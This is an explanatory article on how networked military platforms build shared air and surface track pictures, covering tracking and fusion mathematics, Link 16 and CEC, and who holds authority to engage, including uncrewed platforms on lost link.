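# Shared air and surface pictures among autonomous systems, and who decides to act on them

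## What a shared picture is and what authority to act means

Armed forces link the sensors of their aircraft, ships and ground sites so that everyone works from one list of what is in the air and on the sea. Each entry gives an object's position, its motion and, where someone has worked it out, its identity. Air defence staffs kept such lists by hand on plotting tables during the Second World War; computers now keep them and exchange the entries by radio. A growing number of the platforms that feed the list have no crew, and some of those carry weapons. (A platform is any aircraft, ship, vehicle or ground site, crewed or uncrewed, that carries sensors or weapons.)

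Someone or something has to decide whether to act on an object in the list, and there are three main answers to who that should be. The first is a human commander, typically aboard a warship or in a headquarters, who approves each engagement. The second is the crew of a control aircraft, which directs other aircraft, including uncrewed ones. The third is the platforms themselves. When the radio link to their directors fails, they decide within prior orders, which are permissions and limits that people set before the mission.

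### From a contact to a recognised picture

A contact is an object that a sensor has detected, whether or not anyone knows what it is. An object that returns a radar echo is a contact, and so is a hull in a camera image. A single detection gives only the object's position at one moment. When a computer or an operator links several detections and works out that the object is heading north at 250 metres a second, the result is a track, which is a continuing estimate of one contact's position and motion. Each track has a number that everyone on the network can use to refer to it. If a radar sweeps past every ten seconds, the position shown on the screen between sweeps is a prediction, and it will be wrong if the pilot turns hard.

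The recognised air picture is the agreed list of tracked aircraft in an area, each with an identity. It is meant to include every aircraft there, but no sensor network detects them all. NORAD, the joint command of the United States and Canada, keeps the list for both countries around the clock. Such lists draw on military radar, civil air traffic control and allied forces. A good entry also gives the aircraft's type and flight plan.

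Unlike a track that has only been detected, a recognised track has an identity, such as friendly, neutral or hostile, and a designated unit has weighed the evidence for that identity and is responsible for it. "Unknown" also counts as a recognised identity. In NATO usage, it means that someone assessed the track but could not identify it, whereas a track that nobody has assessed yet is "pending".

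A recognised surface picture does the same for vessels, and navies often call it the recognised maritime picture. The two differ most in how quickly they go out of date. A ship at 20 knots covers about 600 metres in a minute, while a jet at airliner speed covers about 15 kilometres. A five-minute-old position is therefore still roughly right for the ship but about 75 kilometres off for the jet.

The common operational picture is a broader display, identical at several headquarters, that also shows friendly troops, bridges, roads and whatever else commanders need for planning. A track good enough for that display may still be too poor to shoot at. In *Network Centric Warfare* (1999), Alberts, Garstka and Stein call the higher standard "engagement quality information", meaning position, velocity and identity good enough to tell friendly, enemy and neutral forces apart in the area where the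 weapon will fly.

### The theory behind the network

The case for sharing such pictures across a whole force became known as network-centric warfare in the late 1990s. In *Network Centric Warfare*, an article in the naval journal *Proceedings*, Cebrowski and Garstka (1998) called for a "shift in focus from the platform to the network" (quoted in *Rethinking and Revising the Theory of Network-centric Warfare*, from the Oslo peace research institute PRIO). They took commerce as their model, writing that "Nations make war the same way they make wealth" (quoted as an epigraph in *The American strategic approach*), and pointed to firms whose information systems had let them dominate their markets.

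Garstka then co-wrote the 1999 book, in which Alberts and colleagues define the concept as a way of operating that links sensors, decision-makers and the units that fire, so that all of them have a "shared awareness" of the situation. They expect it to bring greater combat power, faster command and "a degree of self-synchronization". The US Defense Department set out the argument for Congress in 2001, according to a summary by AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics. The department argued that a well-networked force shares more information. Sharing and collaboration improve the information and give units a common awareness of the situation, which lets them coordinate themselves and speeds up command. As a result, missions go much better.

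Speed of command is the time a force takes to recognise a situation, weigh its options, choose one and turn it into orders. Alberts and colleagues' example is the Taiwan Strait crisis of the mid-1990s, when a US admiral and his subordinates used e-mail, shared graphics and video conferences to cut the planning for two carrier groups from days to hours. Self-synchronisation is coordination without orders from above. *Enablers of Self-Synchronization for Network-Centric Operations* (Kleinman, Hocevar and colleagues, 2001) describes it as the ability of a well-informed force to organise complex action from the bottom up, guided by unity of effort, a clear statement of the commander's intent and carefully written rules of engagement. Alberts and colleagues also include a "rule set" among its ingredients. The theory therefore still relies on authority. Units can act without fresh orders because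 somebody has written down what they should do in each kind of situation, and prior orders serve much the same purpose for an uncrewed platform.

The advocates had some evidence from an October 1998 experiment tied to an exercise in Korea, in which partly real and partly simulated forces practised stopping hundreds of North Korean special forces boats. Army helicopters, patrol aircraft, gunships and carrier aircraft worked from one picture and divided the boats among themselves. According to Alberts and colleagues, this could cut the number of boats getting through by an order of magnitude and halve the time needed, compared with the older way of operating. These results measure speed and coverage, not how often someone fired at the wrong boat.

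The main early objection concerns that gap. A shared picture can be wrong, and a force that acts faster on a wrong picture makes its mistakes faster. Barnett, a researcher at the US Naval War College, made this objection most sharply in an article that the U.S. Naval Institute published in January 1999. He argued that commanders who receive data sooner will feel that they must act on it sooner, and will shoot before asking questions. They may also respond to their own signals, which a slower opponent has not even noticed. Barnett wanted commanders to use the time that networks save to observe and think. He also feared that everyone would rely on a common picture that was "neither shared nor real", because senior staffs would control what appeared on it.

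In *War Isn't A Rational Business*, Hammes, a US Marine colonel, criticized the same weakness with a different argument. He described the concept as three grids, one to sense, one to command and one to engage, and argued that an enemy who defeats any one of them defeats the whole system. His example was Mogadishu in 1993, where American sensors could not see inside buildings or tell fighters from bystanders outside them. He added that a concept built for uncertainty still works if knowledge turns out to be nearly perfect, but one that assumes perfect knowledge fails without it. The Mogadishu case applies only partly to the sea and the sky, which hide less than a city does. But the failure in Mogadishu was largely one of identification, which is also difficult at sea and in the air.

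Alberts and colleagues answered both criticisms. They wrote that the network offers speed without forcing anyone to use it, and that units sharing an imperfect picture, including what nobody knows, are better off than units in "isolated ignorance". The second point is fair. The first holds for an admiral planning a deployment, but much less well for air defence, where the incoming object determines how fast the defenders must act and, as Alberts and colleagues say themselves, the time to detect, classify and engage a target is short.

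The F-14A fighter, which joined the US fleet in 1972, had a radar that showed its crew target symbols instead of raw echoes. For more than six years, the Navy still directed these fighters as it had directed their predecessors, through controllers on ships and in radar aircraft. In a 1978 exercise, Australian F-111 pilots manoeuvred hard to shake off tracking and got through the fleet's defences. F-14A crews were tracking the F-111s, but a controller aboard a ship sent them to targets that did not exist. The following year, the Navy approved a fleet-wide doctrine called command by negation, which let crews engage at will unless a commander told them otherwise. This is a single exercise, described by advocates of networking, but it shows that the person with the widest picture does not always have the most accurate one, and that having the best picture is separate from having the authority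 to act on it.

### Four jobs that are easy to confuse

An imaginary patrol illustrates the separation. A warship sails with an uncrewed vessel 40 kilometres ahead of it. The crew of a control aircraft nearby directs two armed uncrewed aircraft. All five exchange tracks over a military radio network such as Link 16, which NATO and allied forces use. One of the uncrewed aircraft detects a contact 75 kilometres from the warship, heading towards it at 250 metres a second. The uncrewed vessel reports a contact near the same spot. No reply comes back to the coded radio signal used to identify friendly aircraft. The contact could be an attacker, a civil aircraft off its route or a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. If it holds its course, it will reach the warship in five minutes.

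The first step is producing the track. Sensors and software do nearly all of this work, and it can go wrong in purely physical ways, such as a false echo, a position that is off by two kilometres, or one aircraft that appears as two.

Identifying a contact relies on other evidence, such as the missing reply, its route and its behaviour, so a perfect track can still have the wrong identity. A track number can also jump to a different aircraft and carry over an identity that was correct for the first one.

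Engagement authority is the right to order or permit the use of a weapon against a particular track. Labelling the track hostile does not give anyone that right. The warship's captain might leave a hostile aircraft alone because it has turned for home, or because an airliner is flying behind it. He might also have to act in self-defence against something nobody has identified.

The last step is to carry out the engagement, which means choosing a weapon, launching it, guiding it and, if necessary, breaking off. Machines do much of this too, and the word "automated" causes the most confusion here. Alberts and colleagues describe two modes of the US Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network through which ships share radar measurements. In one, the commander chooses when to engage each target and with which weapon. The other automates the matching of weapons to targets, because there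 may be too many choices and too little time. Automating that matching, which is part of carrying out an engagement, does not determine whether a person must still approve the shot.

### Weapons control orders and the human in the loop

Air defence commanders put their units under a standing weapons control order, which sets how sure a unit must be of a contact's identity before it fires. Three such orders are in common use, and their wording differs slightly between services.

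| Order | Contact identified as friendly | Contact not identified | Contact identified as hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons free | No fire | May fire | May fire |
| Weapons tight | No fire | No fire | May fire |
| Weapons hold | No fire | Only on a direct order | Only on a direct order |

Units keep the right of self-defence under all three orders, and the rules of engagement still apply, so "weapons free" does not permit them to shoot at a known airliner. With the same information about the unidentified contact, the patrol may fire on it under weapons free but not under weapons tight.

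A weapons control order does not specify whether a person or a program applies the test. The usual terms for this describe where a human stands in relation to a loop, the cycle of sensing, deciding and acting. With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot engage a contact until a person approves that engagement. With a human on the loop, the system goes ahead by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system selects and engages contacts, and no one can approve or stop it at that point, although people built it, set its limits and sent it out. Under command by negation, an aircrew goes ahead unless told otherwise, which resembles the on-the-loop arrangement except that a person still fires.

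These labels describe an arrangement at a given moment, so a system's label can change even when its hardware does not. Under "weapons free", a gunner still looks at each target, but for an uncrewed aircraft the same permission may work as a complete decision rule, with nobody checking the targets. Supervision from on the loop also needs a working link and enough time for the supervisor to understand what is happening. If either is missing, a system designed to carry on unless stopped is operating with the human out of the loop.

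Now suppose that jamming or a fault cuts the link between the warship and the uncrewed platforms one minute after the first detection, when the contact is 60 kilometres from the warship and four minutes away. The shorter link between the control aircraft and its two uncrewed aircraft may still work. An uncrewed platform is in a state called lost link when it can no longer exchange messages with whoever directs it.

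If only the warship's commander may authorise an engagement, the uncrewed aircraft hold their fire, and the warship has to rely on its own sensors and weapons. If the control aircraft's crew holds the authority and their link still works, they can decide, closer to the contact but perhaps with fewer people and screens to help them. Both arrangements keep a human in the loop and differ in where that person sits. Under the third, the uncrewed aircraft are cut off from everyone, and no human is involved at the moment of firing. They compare the contact with their prior orders and engage or hold back, within whatever national rules on autonomous weapons allow. In all three cases, it is still unclear whether the uncrewed aircraft and the uncrewed vessel detected one object or two in the first minute of the encounter.

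## How measurements from several platforms become one track

Software has to work out whether the patrol's uncrewed aircraft and uncrewed vessel detected one object or two. Deciding which reports belong to the same object is called association. Fusion then combines those reports into one estimate, which should be more accurate than any single report. Both steps depend on knowing how wrong each report is likely to be.

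### Errors as numbers

The simplest measure of a measurement's uncertainty is its variance, the average of the squared error. A platform whose range reports have a variance of 4 square kilometres is typically wrong by about 2 kilometres, the square root of 4. A track needs several variances because it contains a position and a velocity in more than one direction. A covariance matrix is a table that contains these variances and shows which errors tend to occur together. For example, if a track's speed is too high, its predicted position will probably be too far ahead.

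A radar usually measures distance better than direction. At 75 kilometres, a bearing error of one degree shifts the contact's plotted position 1.3 kilometres sideways, while the range may be right to within 100 metres. The contact therefore lies in a long, thin ellipse across the radar's line of sight. A second radar viewing the contact from the side produces an ellipse roughly at right angles to the first, and combining the two gives a much more accurate position than either alone.

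### From a measurement to an updated track

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual sequence of steps. The computer first puts all measurements into common coordinates and a common time. An aircraft's radar measures range and bearing from the aircraft, so the computer uses the aircraft's position and heading to convert them to a shared grid. It also has to use the time of measurement, not the time of arrival, because a contact moving at 250 metres a second travels half a kilometre in two seconds. Errors in a platform's own position, heading or clock shift everything it reports, and ordinary filtering does not average them out.

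The computer then predicts where each existing track should be at the moment of the new measurement:

x′ = F x  and  P′ = F P Fᵀ + Q

Here x is the list of positions and velocities, P is its covariance matrix, and the dash marks a prediction. F contains the rule for motion, for instance that the new position equals the old one plus velocity times elapsed time. Fᵀ is F with its rows and columns swapped. Q adds uncertainty for turns and accelerations that the rule leaves out. If a track's speed is uncertain by 20 metres a second, that alone makes its position uncertain by 200 metres after ten seconds and 1.2 kilometres after a minute.

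This step is weakest when a target manoeuvres hard. Lennartsson, Sjanic and Hendeby note in *Estimation and Prediction for Advanced Situational Awareness*, a research plan from Linköping University and the aircraft maker Saab, that a fighter can manoeuvre so sharply that the filter loses track of it. The Australian F-111 pilots tried to do this in the 1978 exercise. The plan suggests starting with several motion models run side by side, which could include one for steady flight and one for turns.

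Most pairings of a new measurement with an existing track are absurd, and the computer rules them out by statistical distance, which measures a gap in units of the expected error:

d² = vᵀ S⁻¹ v,  with v = z − H x′ and S = H P′ Hᵀ + R

In this formula, z is the measurement, H picks out the parts of the track that the sensor measures, and v is the gap between the measured and predicted values. S is the uncertainty of that gap, which combines the uncertainty of the prediction with R, the sensor's error. For a measurement with two components, Gammelli and colleagues give a limit of about 9.21, which admits 99% of the correct pairings if the stated errors are right.

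Suppose the uncrewed aircraft's track has a variance of 1 square kilometre in each direction, the vessel's measurement has a variance of 0.25, and the two are 3 kilometres apart. Then d² is 9 divided by 1.25, or 7.2, and both could come from the same object. If the aircraft had followed the contact for longer and its track had a variance of only 0.25, the same 3-kilometre gap would give a d² of 18, and the computer would treat them as two objects. The result therefore depends on the stated errors as well as the distance.

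### Choosing among plausible pairings

Several measurements may pass this test for one track, and one measurement may pass it for several tracks. The simplest rule, global nearest neighbour, picks the set of one-to-one pairings with the smallest total distance. It is fast, but it commits to each pairing immediately, so when two aircraft cross paths, their tracks can swap, along with any identities attached to them. Joint probabilistic data association instead updates each track with a weighted mix of all plausible measurements and enlarges the covariance when they disagree.

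Multiple-hypothesis tracking, which goes back to a 1979 paper by Reid, postpones deciding which measurements belong to which track. The computer keeps several complete explanations and drops the improbable ones as more measurements arrive. If two aircraft meet and two emerge, one explanation is that they crossed and another is that they turned away from each other. Their later courses may show which is right. In the meantime, the picture usually has to show a single best guess, so an operator may see two clear tracks while the computer still assigns almost equal probability to both explanations.

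Matching measurements to tracks is difficult because there are so many possible combinations. After a single sweep, ten measurements can pair with ten tracks in more than 3.6 million ways. Wolf, Wolff and colleagues (2025), in *Track-to-Track Association for Collective Perception based on Stochastic Optimization*, point out that finding the best association across three or more sensors is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case in a manageable time. Their method starts from a valid grouping of tracks and changes it at random, favouring changes that make the grouping more probable.

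The method also treats a missing report as evidence. Suppose each of two platforms detects any object in the area nine times out of ten. The probability that both detect a single object is 0.81. If there are two objects, the probability that each platform detects a different one and misses the other is 0.0081. This makes one object a hundred times more probable than two, before the computer accounts for the distance between the reports. The calculation is misleading if a platform could not have detected one of the objects, perhaps because a low-flying aircraft was below its radar horizon.

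### The Kalman update, and when to start or drop a track

Once the computer has chosen a pairing, a Kalman filter updates the track:

K = P′ Hᵀ S⁻¹,  x = x′ + K v,  P = (I − K H) P′

The gain, K, determines how far the estimate moves towards the measurement, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves whatever it multiplies unchanged. For example, suppose platform A measures a contact at 10 kilometres along a line, with a variance of 4, and platform B measures it at 12 kilometres, with a variance of 1. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1), or 0.8, so the estimate moves 80% of the way from A's measurement to B's, to 11.6 kilometres, with a variance of 0.8.

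Adding up information, which is the inverse of the variance, gives the same answer. A contributes 0.25 and B contributes 1, for a total of 1.25, whose inverse is 0.8. Methods for fusing data across a network build on this addition, which holds for independent sources.

A measurement that fits no track may come from a new object or from clutter, such as an echo from the sea. A common rule confirms a track after a set number of detections, say three in the last five sweeps. With ten seconds between sweeps, this takes at least 20 seconds, during which the patrol's contact flies 5 kilometres. A looser rule confirms the contact sooner but lets more false tracks into the picture. When a confirmed track stops receiving measurements, the computer keeps predicting its position for a while, lets its covariance grow and eventually deletes the track.

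### Sending measurements or finished tracks

Platforms can send all their measurements to one place, where a single filter combines them. Gammelli and colleagues call this central fusion "the gold standard" where bandwidth and computing power permit. The filter has every measurement with its own error, so it can test and correct the pairings directly. But sending raw measurements takes a lot of radio capacity, and everyone loses the shared picture if the central computer fails.

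Alternatively, each platform runs its own filter and sends finished tracks with their covariances. This uses less bandwidth and works easily with different kinds of sensors, but Wolf and colleagues note that it is less accurate. The receiver is also unlikely to be able to correct a mistaken pairing the sender made before producing the track.

In principle, platforms can send condensed data without losing accuracy. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of two drones that follow the same target. Both share a starting estimate with a ground station, and once a second each sends only the information it has gained since then. The station adds up the gains and gets exactly the result it would have got from the raw measurements. This works only if the drones and the station all use the same starting estimate and none of them counts a gain twice. Ordinary finished tracks don't guarantee these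 conditions, because they mix a platform's own measurements with data it has received from others.

### Counting the same report twice

Suppose the warship fuses A's report into its own track and passes the result to the control aircraft, which relays it to B and back to A. Each platform that receives it may treat it as new evidence. The table shows how the estimate of the contact on the line changes if A's report returns and the computer counts it ten more times. The last column gives the estimate's actual variance, assuming A and B described their own errors correctly.

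| Reports in the estimate | Position | Stated variance | Real variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 10 km | 4 | 4 |
| B alone | 12 km | 1 | 1 |
| A and B, once each | 11.6 km | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| A eleven times, B once | about 10.5 km | 0.27 | 2.2 |

The estimate has moved away from the better sensor's report and is now less accurate than B's report alone. Its stated error has shrunk to about half a kilometre, but its actual error is about one and a half kilometres.

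A variance that is too small can also cause association errors. Suppose a third, very accurate sensor with a variance of 0.1 correctly measures the contact at 13 kilometres. Between this measurement and the correct estimate of 11.6 kilometres, d² is about 2.2, well below the 99% limit of 6.63 for a single quantity. Between the measurement and the double-counted estimate, d² is about 16.6, so the computer rejects its most accurate measurement and may start a second track for an aircraft already in the picture.

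Even two platforms can understate their uncertainty by counting the same information more than once. *State Estimation*, a 2026 text, shows that fusing an estimate with itself halves the stated covariance. It also describes two platforms that take turns sending each other their estimates. If both start with a variance of 1, treat every message as independent and take no new measurements, the receiver's stated variance after each of the first four messages is 1/2, 1/3, 1/5 and 1/8.

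Lennartsson and colleagues call the problem "data incest" and list it among the open questions for networked fighter aircraft. Removing echoes would not fully solve it, because two tracks can have related errors even if the platforms have never exchanged messages. For example, if both filters assume straight flight and the aircraft turns, both predictions err in the same direction. *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* (2026) lists shared starting estimates, overlapping observations, common motion models and relayed information as causes of related errors.

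### Covariance intersection

Julier and Uhlmann published a cautious way of fusing such tracks in 1997. Covariance intersection replaces the sum of the information with a weighted average:

P⁻¹ = ω P₁⁻¹ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹
x = P (ω P₁⁻¹ x₁ + (1 − ω) P₂⁻¹ x₂)

The computer chooses the weight ω, between 0 and 1, that gives the smallest overall uncertainty. Because the weights add up to one, averaging an estimate with itself leaves the estimate and its covariance unchanged. For the contact on the line, giving B all the weight produces the smallest variance, so the result is 12 kilometres with a variance of 1, however often A's report comes back.

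Covariance intersection is more useful in two dimensions, where each platform may be better in a different direction. Suppose one estimate has variances of 4 east–west and 1 north–south, and the other has 1 and 4. Naive fusion, which assumes the estimates are independent, adds their inverse variances, 0.25 and 1, on each axis and gets a variance of 0.8. Covariance intersection gives each estimate half the weight and gets 1.6. Both methods give the same position for the contact and differ only in the variance.

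If the two estimates are independent, the naive variance of 0.8 is correct. If their errors are correlated, the real variance can reach 1.44 along either axis and 1.6 along the diagonals. A platform that does not know the correlation therefore cannot give a figure below 1.6 that is safe in every direction and every case.

When the sources are in fact independent, this caution makes the stated variance twice the real one, which overstates the typical error by about 40%. The larger covariance lets more wrong pairings pass the distance test, and a system that requires a certain accuracy before a weapon may use a track could reject a track that is accurate enough. In the example on the line, covariance intersection discards A's report entirely, although an independent report from A would have reduced the variance from 1 to 0.8. *Source-Resolved Collective Cognition in Robotics* (2026) calls the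 gap "the price of not knowing the correlation" and gives it as a reason to measure the correlation instead of guarding against the worst case.

*Federated Calibration of Motion Uncertainty for UAV Tracking in Multi-Operator ISAC Systems* (2026) compares naive fusion with covariance intersection on artificial data. It keeps the uncertainty of each drone track fixed and raises the correlation between the tracks' errors in steps of 5,000 samples each. As the correlation rises, regions that should contain the true state 95% of the time contain it less often under naive fusion, but always more than 95% of the time under covariance intersection. A method given the true correlation stays close to 95%, an advantage that covariance intersection gives up. The artificial errors all follow a bell curve, so the test does not cover sensors whose reported accuracy is wrong.

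The drones in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Obstacle Detection and Tracking in a Maritime Scenario* use covariance intersection to track objects at sea. Each drone estimates an object's position and velocity but sends only the position and its covariance. The receiver tests whether two tracks match before fusing them, because covariance intersection cannot do this itself. If the tracks belong to different ships, it calculates a cautious average of their positions and reports one ship at a place where there may be none.

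### Fusing without a centre

Platforms can also combine their measurements without a central computer. In a consensus filter, each platform calculates the information its own measurements provide, then repeatedly averages the result with its neighbours' values. If the network is connected and the averaging weights are suitable, all platforms approach the same average. Multiplying this average by the number of platforms gives the total that a central computer would have calculated.

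For example, three platforms might form a chain in which A and C can each reach only B. A's measurements contribute information of 0.25, B's contribute 1 and C's contribute 0.5, for a total of 1.75. In each round, every platform averages the figures, giving a weight of one third to each neighbour's and the rest to its own, and multiplies the result by three to estimate the total. After one round, B has the correct total, but A's estimate is 1.5 and C's is 2. Because C's estimate is too high, its stated error is too small until further rounds even out the differences.

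The method also depends on knowing how many platforms are taking part. If C's link fails before the first round and nobody notices, A and B agree on an average of 0.625 and still multiply it by three. They get 1.875 instead of 1.25, which gives a variance of 0.53 instead of 0.8. Gammelli and colleagues warn that repeated averaging can also count the same evidence more than once if platforms share more than their own new measurements. In doubtful cases, they recommend combining neighbours' estimates by covariance intersection, which avoids this double counting but gives a larger stated error.

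Instead of guarding against double counting, a platform can record where each piece of information came from. Xia, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Triggered Distributed Target Tracking via PRIMEX*, do so with prime numbers. Every measurement gets its own prime, and the code of an estimate is the product of the primes that went into it. An estimate made from measurements 2, 3 and 5 has the code 30, and one made from 3, 5 and 7 has the code 105. Their greatest common divisor, 15, identifies the shared measurements 3 and 5. Their least common multiple, 210, identifies everything in the fused estimate. The fusion rule multiplies the two probability distributions and divides by the distribution of the shared part, so that the shared evidence counts once. (In practice, the computer uses a string of zeros and ones, which does the same job with less arithmetic.)

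A platform also uses its code to decide when to transmit. It sends an update only if the code has gained a measurement since the last transmission, hence "event-triggered" in the paper's title. This saves bandwidth and could also make the platform harder to find, since Lennartsson and colleagues cite the risk of detection as a reason for fighter aircraft to communicate sparingly.

Xia and colleagues simulated 40 nodes tracking one target for 50 time steps and averaged the results over 100 runs. Nine nodes had sensors, and the other 31 only relayed and fused data. With seven rounds of messages per time step, the method came close to central fusion and was much more accurate than covariance intersection. With very few rounds, covariance intersection was slightly better, because each node keeps only its latest estimate and has to approximate the shared part, and this approximation is poor until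 the codes have spread through the network. A force under jamming may be limited to very few rounds. The codes also cannot remove the correlation that comes from a common motion model. Because the simulation had only one target, it did not test association.

*Asynchronous Distributed Multi-Sensor Fusion Over Sensor Track Hypotheses* (Draves, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) addresses association. Its simulated satellites track aircraft but measure only direction, so fixing a position takes at least two of them. Each satellite links its own measurements into local tracks and sends these to fusion nodes, where they may arrive at different times and out of order. A fusion node forms hypotheses about which local tracks belong to the same aircraft, scores how well each combination fits, and discards those that fit worst.

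This method applies multiple-hypothesis tracking to whole tracks instead of single measurements, which leaves far fewer combinations to examine. The fusion nodes exchange lists of track numbers, and when the lists overlap, simple rules determine which node drops the duplicates. Because the nodes never send each other fused estimates, the kind of echo shown in the table above cannot arise between them.

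The test used a constellation of 108 satellites, ten of which observed a cluster of aircraft that slowly separated. Two fusion nodes with overlapping data produced exactly the same track histories as one central node. The method resolved the cluster much sooner than a nearest-neighbour tracker, which had trouble with the early pairings and tended to create duplicate tracks. The comparison slightly favoured the new method, because Draves and colleagues scored it on its final hypotheses but the older tracker on its choices at each moment.

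The new method produced clean pairings partly because it discarded local tracks with confused early measurements, leaving fewer than 80% of the local tracks in the best hypotheses. One aircraft had few local tracks to begin with. Those that remained showed it from only one direction, and its estimated position drifted. The simulation was also short and assumed a constant delay of 10 milliseconds between the fusion nodes, so it is weak evidence of how the method would perform on a network that loses its links.

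### When shared data makes the picture worse

Simulations of road vehicles show most clearly what happens when platforms add shared data they cannot match properly. Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues (2026), in *How the Fusion of Onboard Sensors and V2X Data can improve*, modelled a four-lane motorway on which half the vehicles broadcast everything they detected. ("V2X" means radio links between a vehicle and its surroundings.) Using only its own sensors, a car correctly located about 71% of the vehicles within 50 metres, because other vehicles blocked its view. With error-free shared data, it located about 98%, even at long range.

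The researchers then added errors. In their high-noise case, the typical position error was about one twentieth of the distance, or 10 metres at 200 metres. Detection within 50 metres fell to 50% with the car's own sensors alone and to around 75% with shared data. Sharing still helped the car find real vehicles, but it also produced ghosts, or nonexistent vehicles. On average, the fused picture contained about four vehicles too many in each 50-metre band of distance from the car. At the simulated density of 60 vehicles per kilometre, such a band contains only about six real vehicles, counting both ahead and behind. With accurate sensors, errors in the senders' satellite positions still added about one ghost per band.

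The number of senders matters too. A companion simulation, *Fusion or Confusion?* (Mohammadisarab, Sepulcre and colleagues, 2025), varied the share of vehicles that broadcast, from 0 to 100%. With small errors, a 50% share was enough to locate over 97% of vehicles out to 300 metres. But as more vehicles broadcast, the position errors of correctly matched nearby vehicles grew in every case. The number of ghosts rose sharply when sensor noise was high, especially if satellite positions were also poor. The satellite errors reduced detection of real vehicles by only about 2%, so the detection rate alone doesn't capture most of the harm they caused.

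Some ghosts appeared even in the most favourable case. The matching rule allowed only one track from each sender in a group, so a second track from the same sender stayed in the picture as an extra vehicle, however close it was to the group. Both simulations used covariance intersection, which did not prevent these ghosts because the matching mistakes happened before fusion.

The matching method probably made the results worse than necessary. It compared tracks by distance in metres and ignored their covariances, so a gap of 5 metres counted the same between two precise tracks as between two uncertain ones. It also started afresh at every time step, without a rule, such as requiring three detections in five sweeps, that might have removed short-lived ghosts. The ghost count includes real vehicles that the system placed more than 5 metres from their true position.

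These simulations did not include ships or aircraft, and in open sea or sky the gaps between objects are usually much larger than the errors in their positions. Aircraft in close formation and small boats in a crowded strait are more like the cars on the motorway. If several platforms report two aircraft flying 300 metres apart, with position errors of a kilometre, the two could easily appear as one track or as four.

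## How the network shares tracks or measurements

Two networks used by American forces try to prevent such ghosts in opposite ways. Link 16 platforms exchange finished tracks, and only one platform at a time reports each track. Platforms on the Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC) all send their radar measurements, and each computes the whole picture for itself.

### Link 16: one reporter for each track

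Link 16 is a radio network that runs to a timetable. The timetable repeats every 12 seconds and contains 1,536 time slots, or 128 a second, according to the Air Land Sea Application Center's *Introduction to Tactical Digital Information Link J and Quick Reference Guide* (2000), a US manual for newcomers. Some slots carry a platform's own position, and others carry tracks of other aircraft, orders or voice. Planners divide the slots among platforms and purposes before the mission, so the network needs no control station and keeps working if any one member drops out. The radios work only within line of sight, so another terminal has to relay messages beyond the horizon.

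Suppose the control aircraft in the imaginary patrol is the first to track the contact. Its computer filters the radar measurements into a track and gives the track a number from a block set aside for that aircraft. It then sends the number, position, altitude, course, speed and identity, and a single track quality value from 0 to 15 in place of the covariance matrix. The highest value requires a position accurate to within about 15 metres, and zero marks a track that doesn't come from a sensor in real time.

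Next, the warship's radar detects the same aircraft. The ship's computer compares the new track with the one it has received and, if they match, uses the existing track number. The platform with the better track has reporting responsibility, meaning that only it transmits the track. If the warship's track later becomes the better one, the warship takes over reporting under the same number. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff also state that rules for matching tracks and rules for reporting responsibility determine who reports a track.

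*Trade-Offs in Sensor Networking* (Bath, 2002) calls this method track selection. Each of the other platforms has two versions of the track, its own and the best remote one, and picks between them. Because it doesn't fuse the two, it avoids double counting, but it also loses the benefit of combining radars that view an aircraft from different sides, which Bath says can reduce the uncertainty by a factor of 10 or more. Bath led the group at Johns Hopkins University that developed CEC's algorithms, so he is not a neutral judge of the two designs.

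Duplicate tracks appear when the matching fails. If the warship's computer treats its track as new, it assigns a second number, and both platforms report the same aircraft under different numbers. Link 16 has messages for reporting that two numbers belong to one object, but a person or a system has to detect the duplicate first.

Fighters under a controller instead send their radar detections to the controlling platform, whose computer compares them with the tracks it already holds and creates new tracks only for detections that match none. Each friendly platform also regularly transmits its encrypted position and identity, often with its fuel and weapons status.

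The weak point is the time between reports. If a track gets one report in each 12-second cycle, an aircraft at 250 metres a second flies 3 kilometres before the next one. The receiver can predict most of that movement as long as the aircraft flies straight. If the aircraft starts a 3 g turn just after a report, it will be about 2 kilometres from its predicted position when the next report arrives. With a report every 2 seconds, the error would be about 60 metres.

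### CEC: every measurement to every platform

CEC has no reporting responsibility because every platform that measures a contact reports it. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which conceived the system in the 1970s, explains the steps in *The Cooperative Engagement Capability* (1995). Once a ship's radar has at least a tentative track, it passes each measurement of distance, bearing and elevation to the ship's CEC processor, which sends it to the other members. Each processor then converts the incoming measurements to its own coordinates, matches them to tracks and updates those tracks.

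All the processors use the same algorithms and, ideally, the same data, so they should arrive at the same tracks. The system also keeps the track numbers the same everywhere. If a headland hides a contact from one ship, that ship maintains its track using measurements from the others. A ship can fire at an aircraft that its own radar has never detected and guide the missile with another ship's data.

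Sharing measurements instead of finished tracks helps most when a target turns. Suppose two identical radars each measure an aircraft every 2 seconds. If they share measurements, the filter receives one every second on average. The error from an unexpected turn grows with the square of the interval between measurements, so halving the interval cuts that error to a quarter. Combining two finished tracks halves the variance but leaves the turning error unchanged, because each filter still receives a measurement only every 2 seconds. Bath calculates that the two methods perform about equally for an object that cannot manoeuvre, such as part of a ballistic missile above the atmosphere.

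Mixing fast and slow radars also makes swaps of tracks or identities less likely. An airborne warning radar that updates slowly has a large area of uncertainty around each track, and a second aircraft can easily fly into it. Bath estimates that matching the slow radar's measurements to a track that a faster radar also updates can make a swap at least ten times less likely.

The table shows how much a platform with a three-dimensional radar has to send for each update, according to Bath.

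| Method | What the platform sends | Quantity |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing measurements, as on CEC | Distance, bearing, elevation and the variance of each | 6 numbers |
| Sharing tracks with a full description of their errors | Position, velocity, covariances and possible errors from turns | 33 numbers |
| Sharing tracks with a shortened description | Position, velocity and simplified covariances | 15 numbers |
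| Selecting the best track, as on Link 16 | Position, velocity and a quality value | About 6 numbers |

A CEC update is as short as a Link 16 update, but CEC sends many more of them. If five platforms measure the same 100 aircraft every 2 seconds, they send 250 updates a second. If only one platform reports each aircraft, once every 12 seconds, the total is about eight updates a second.

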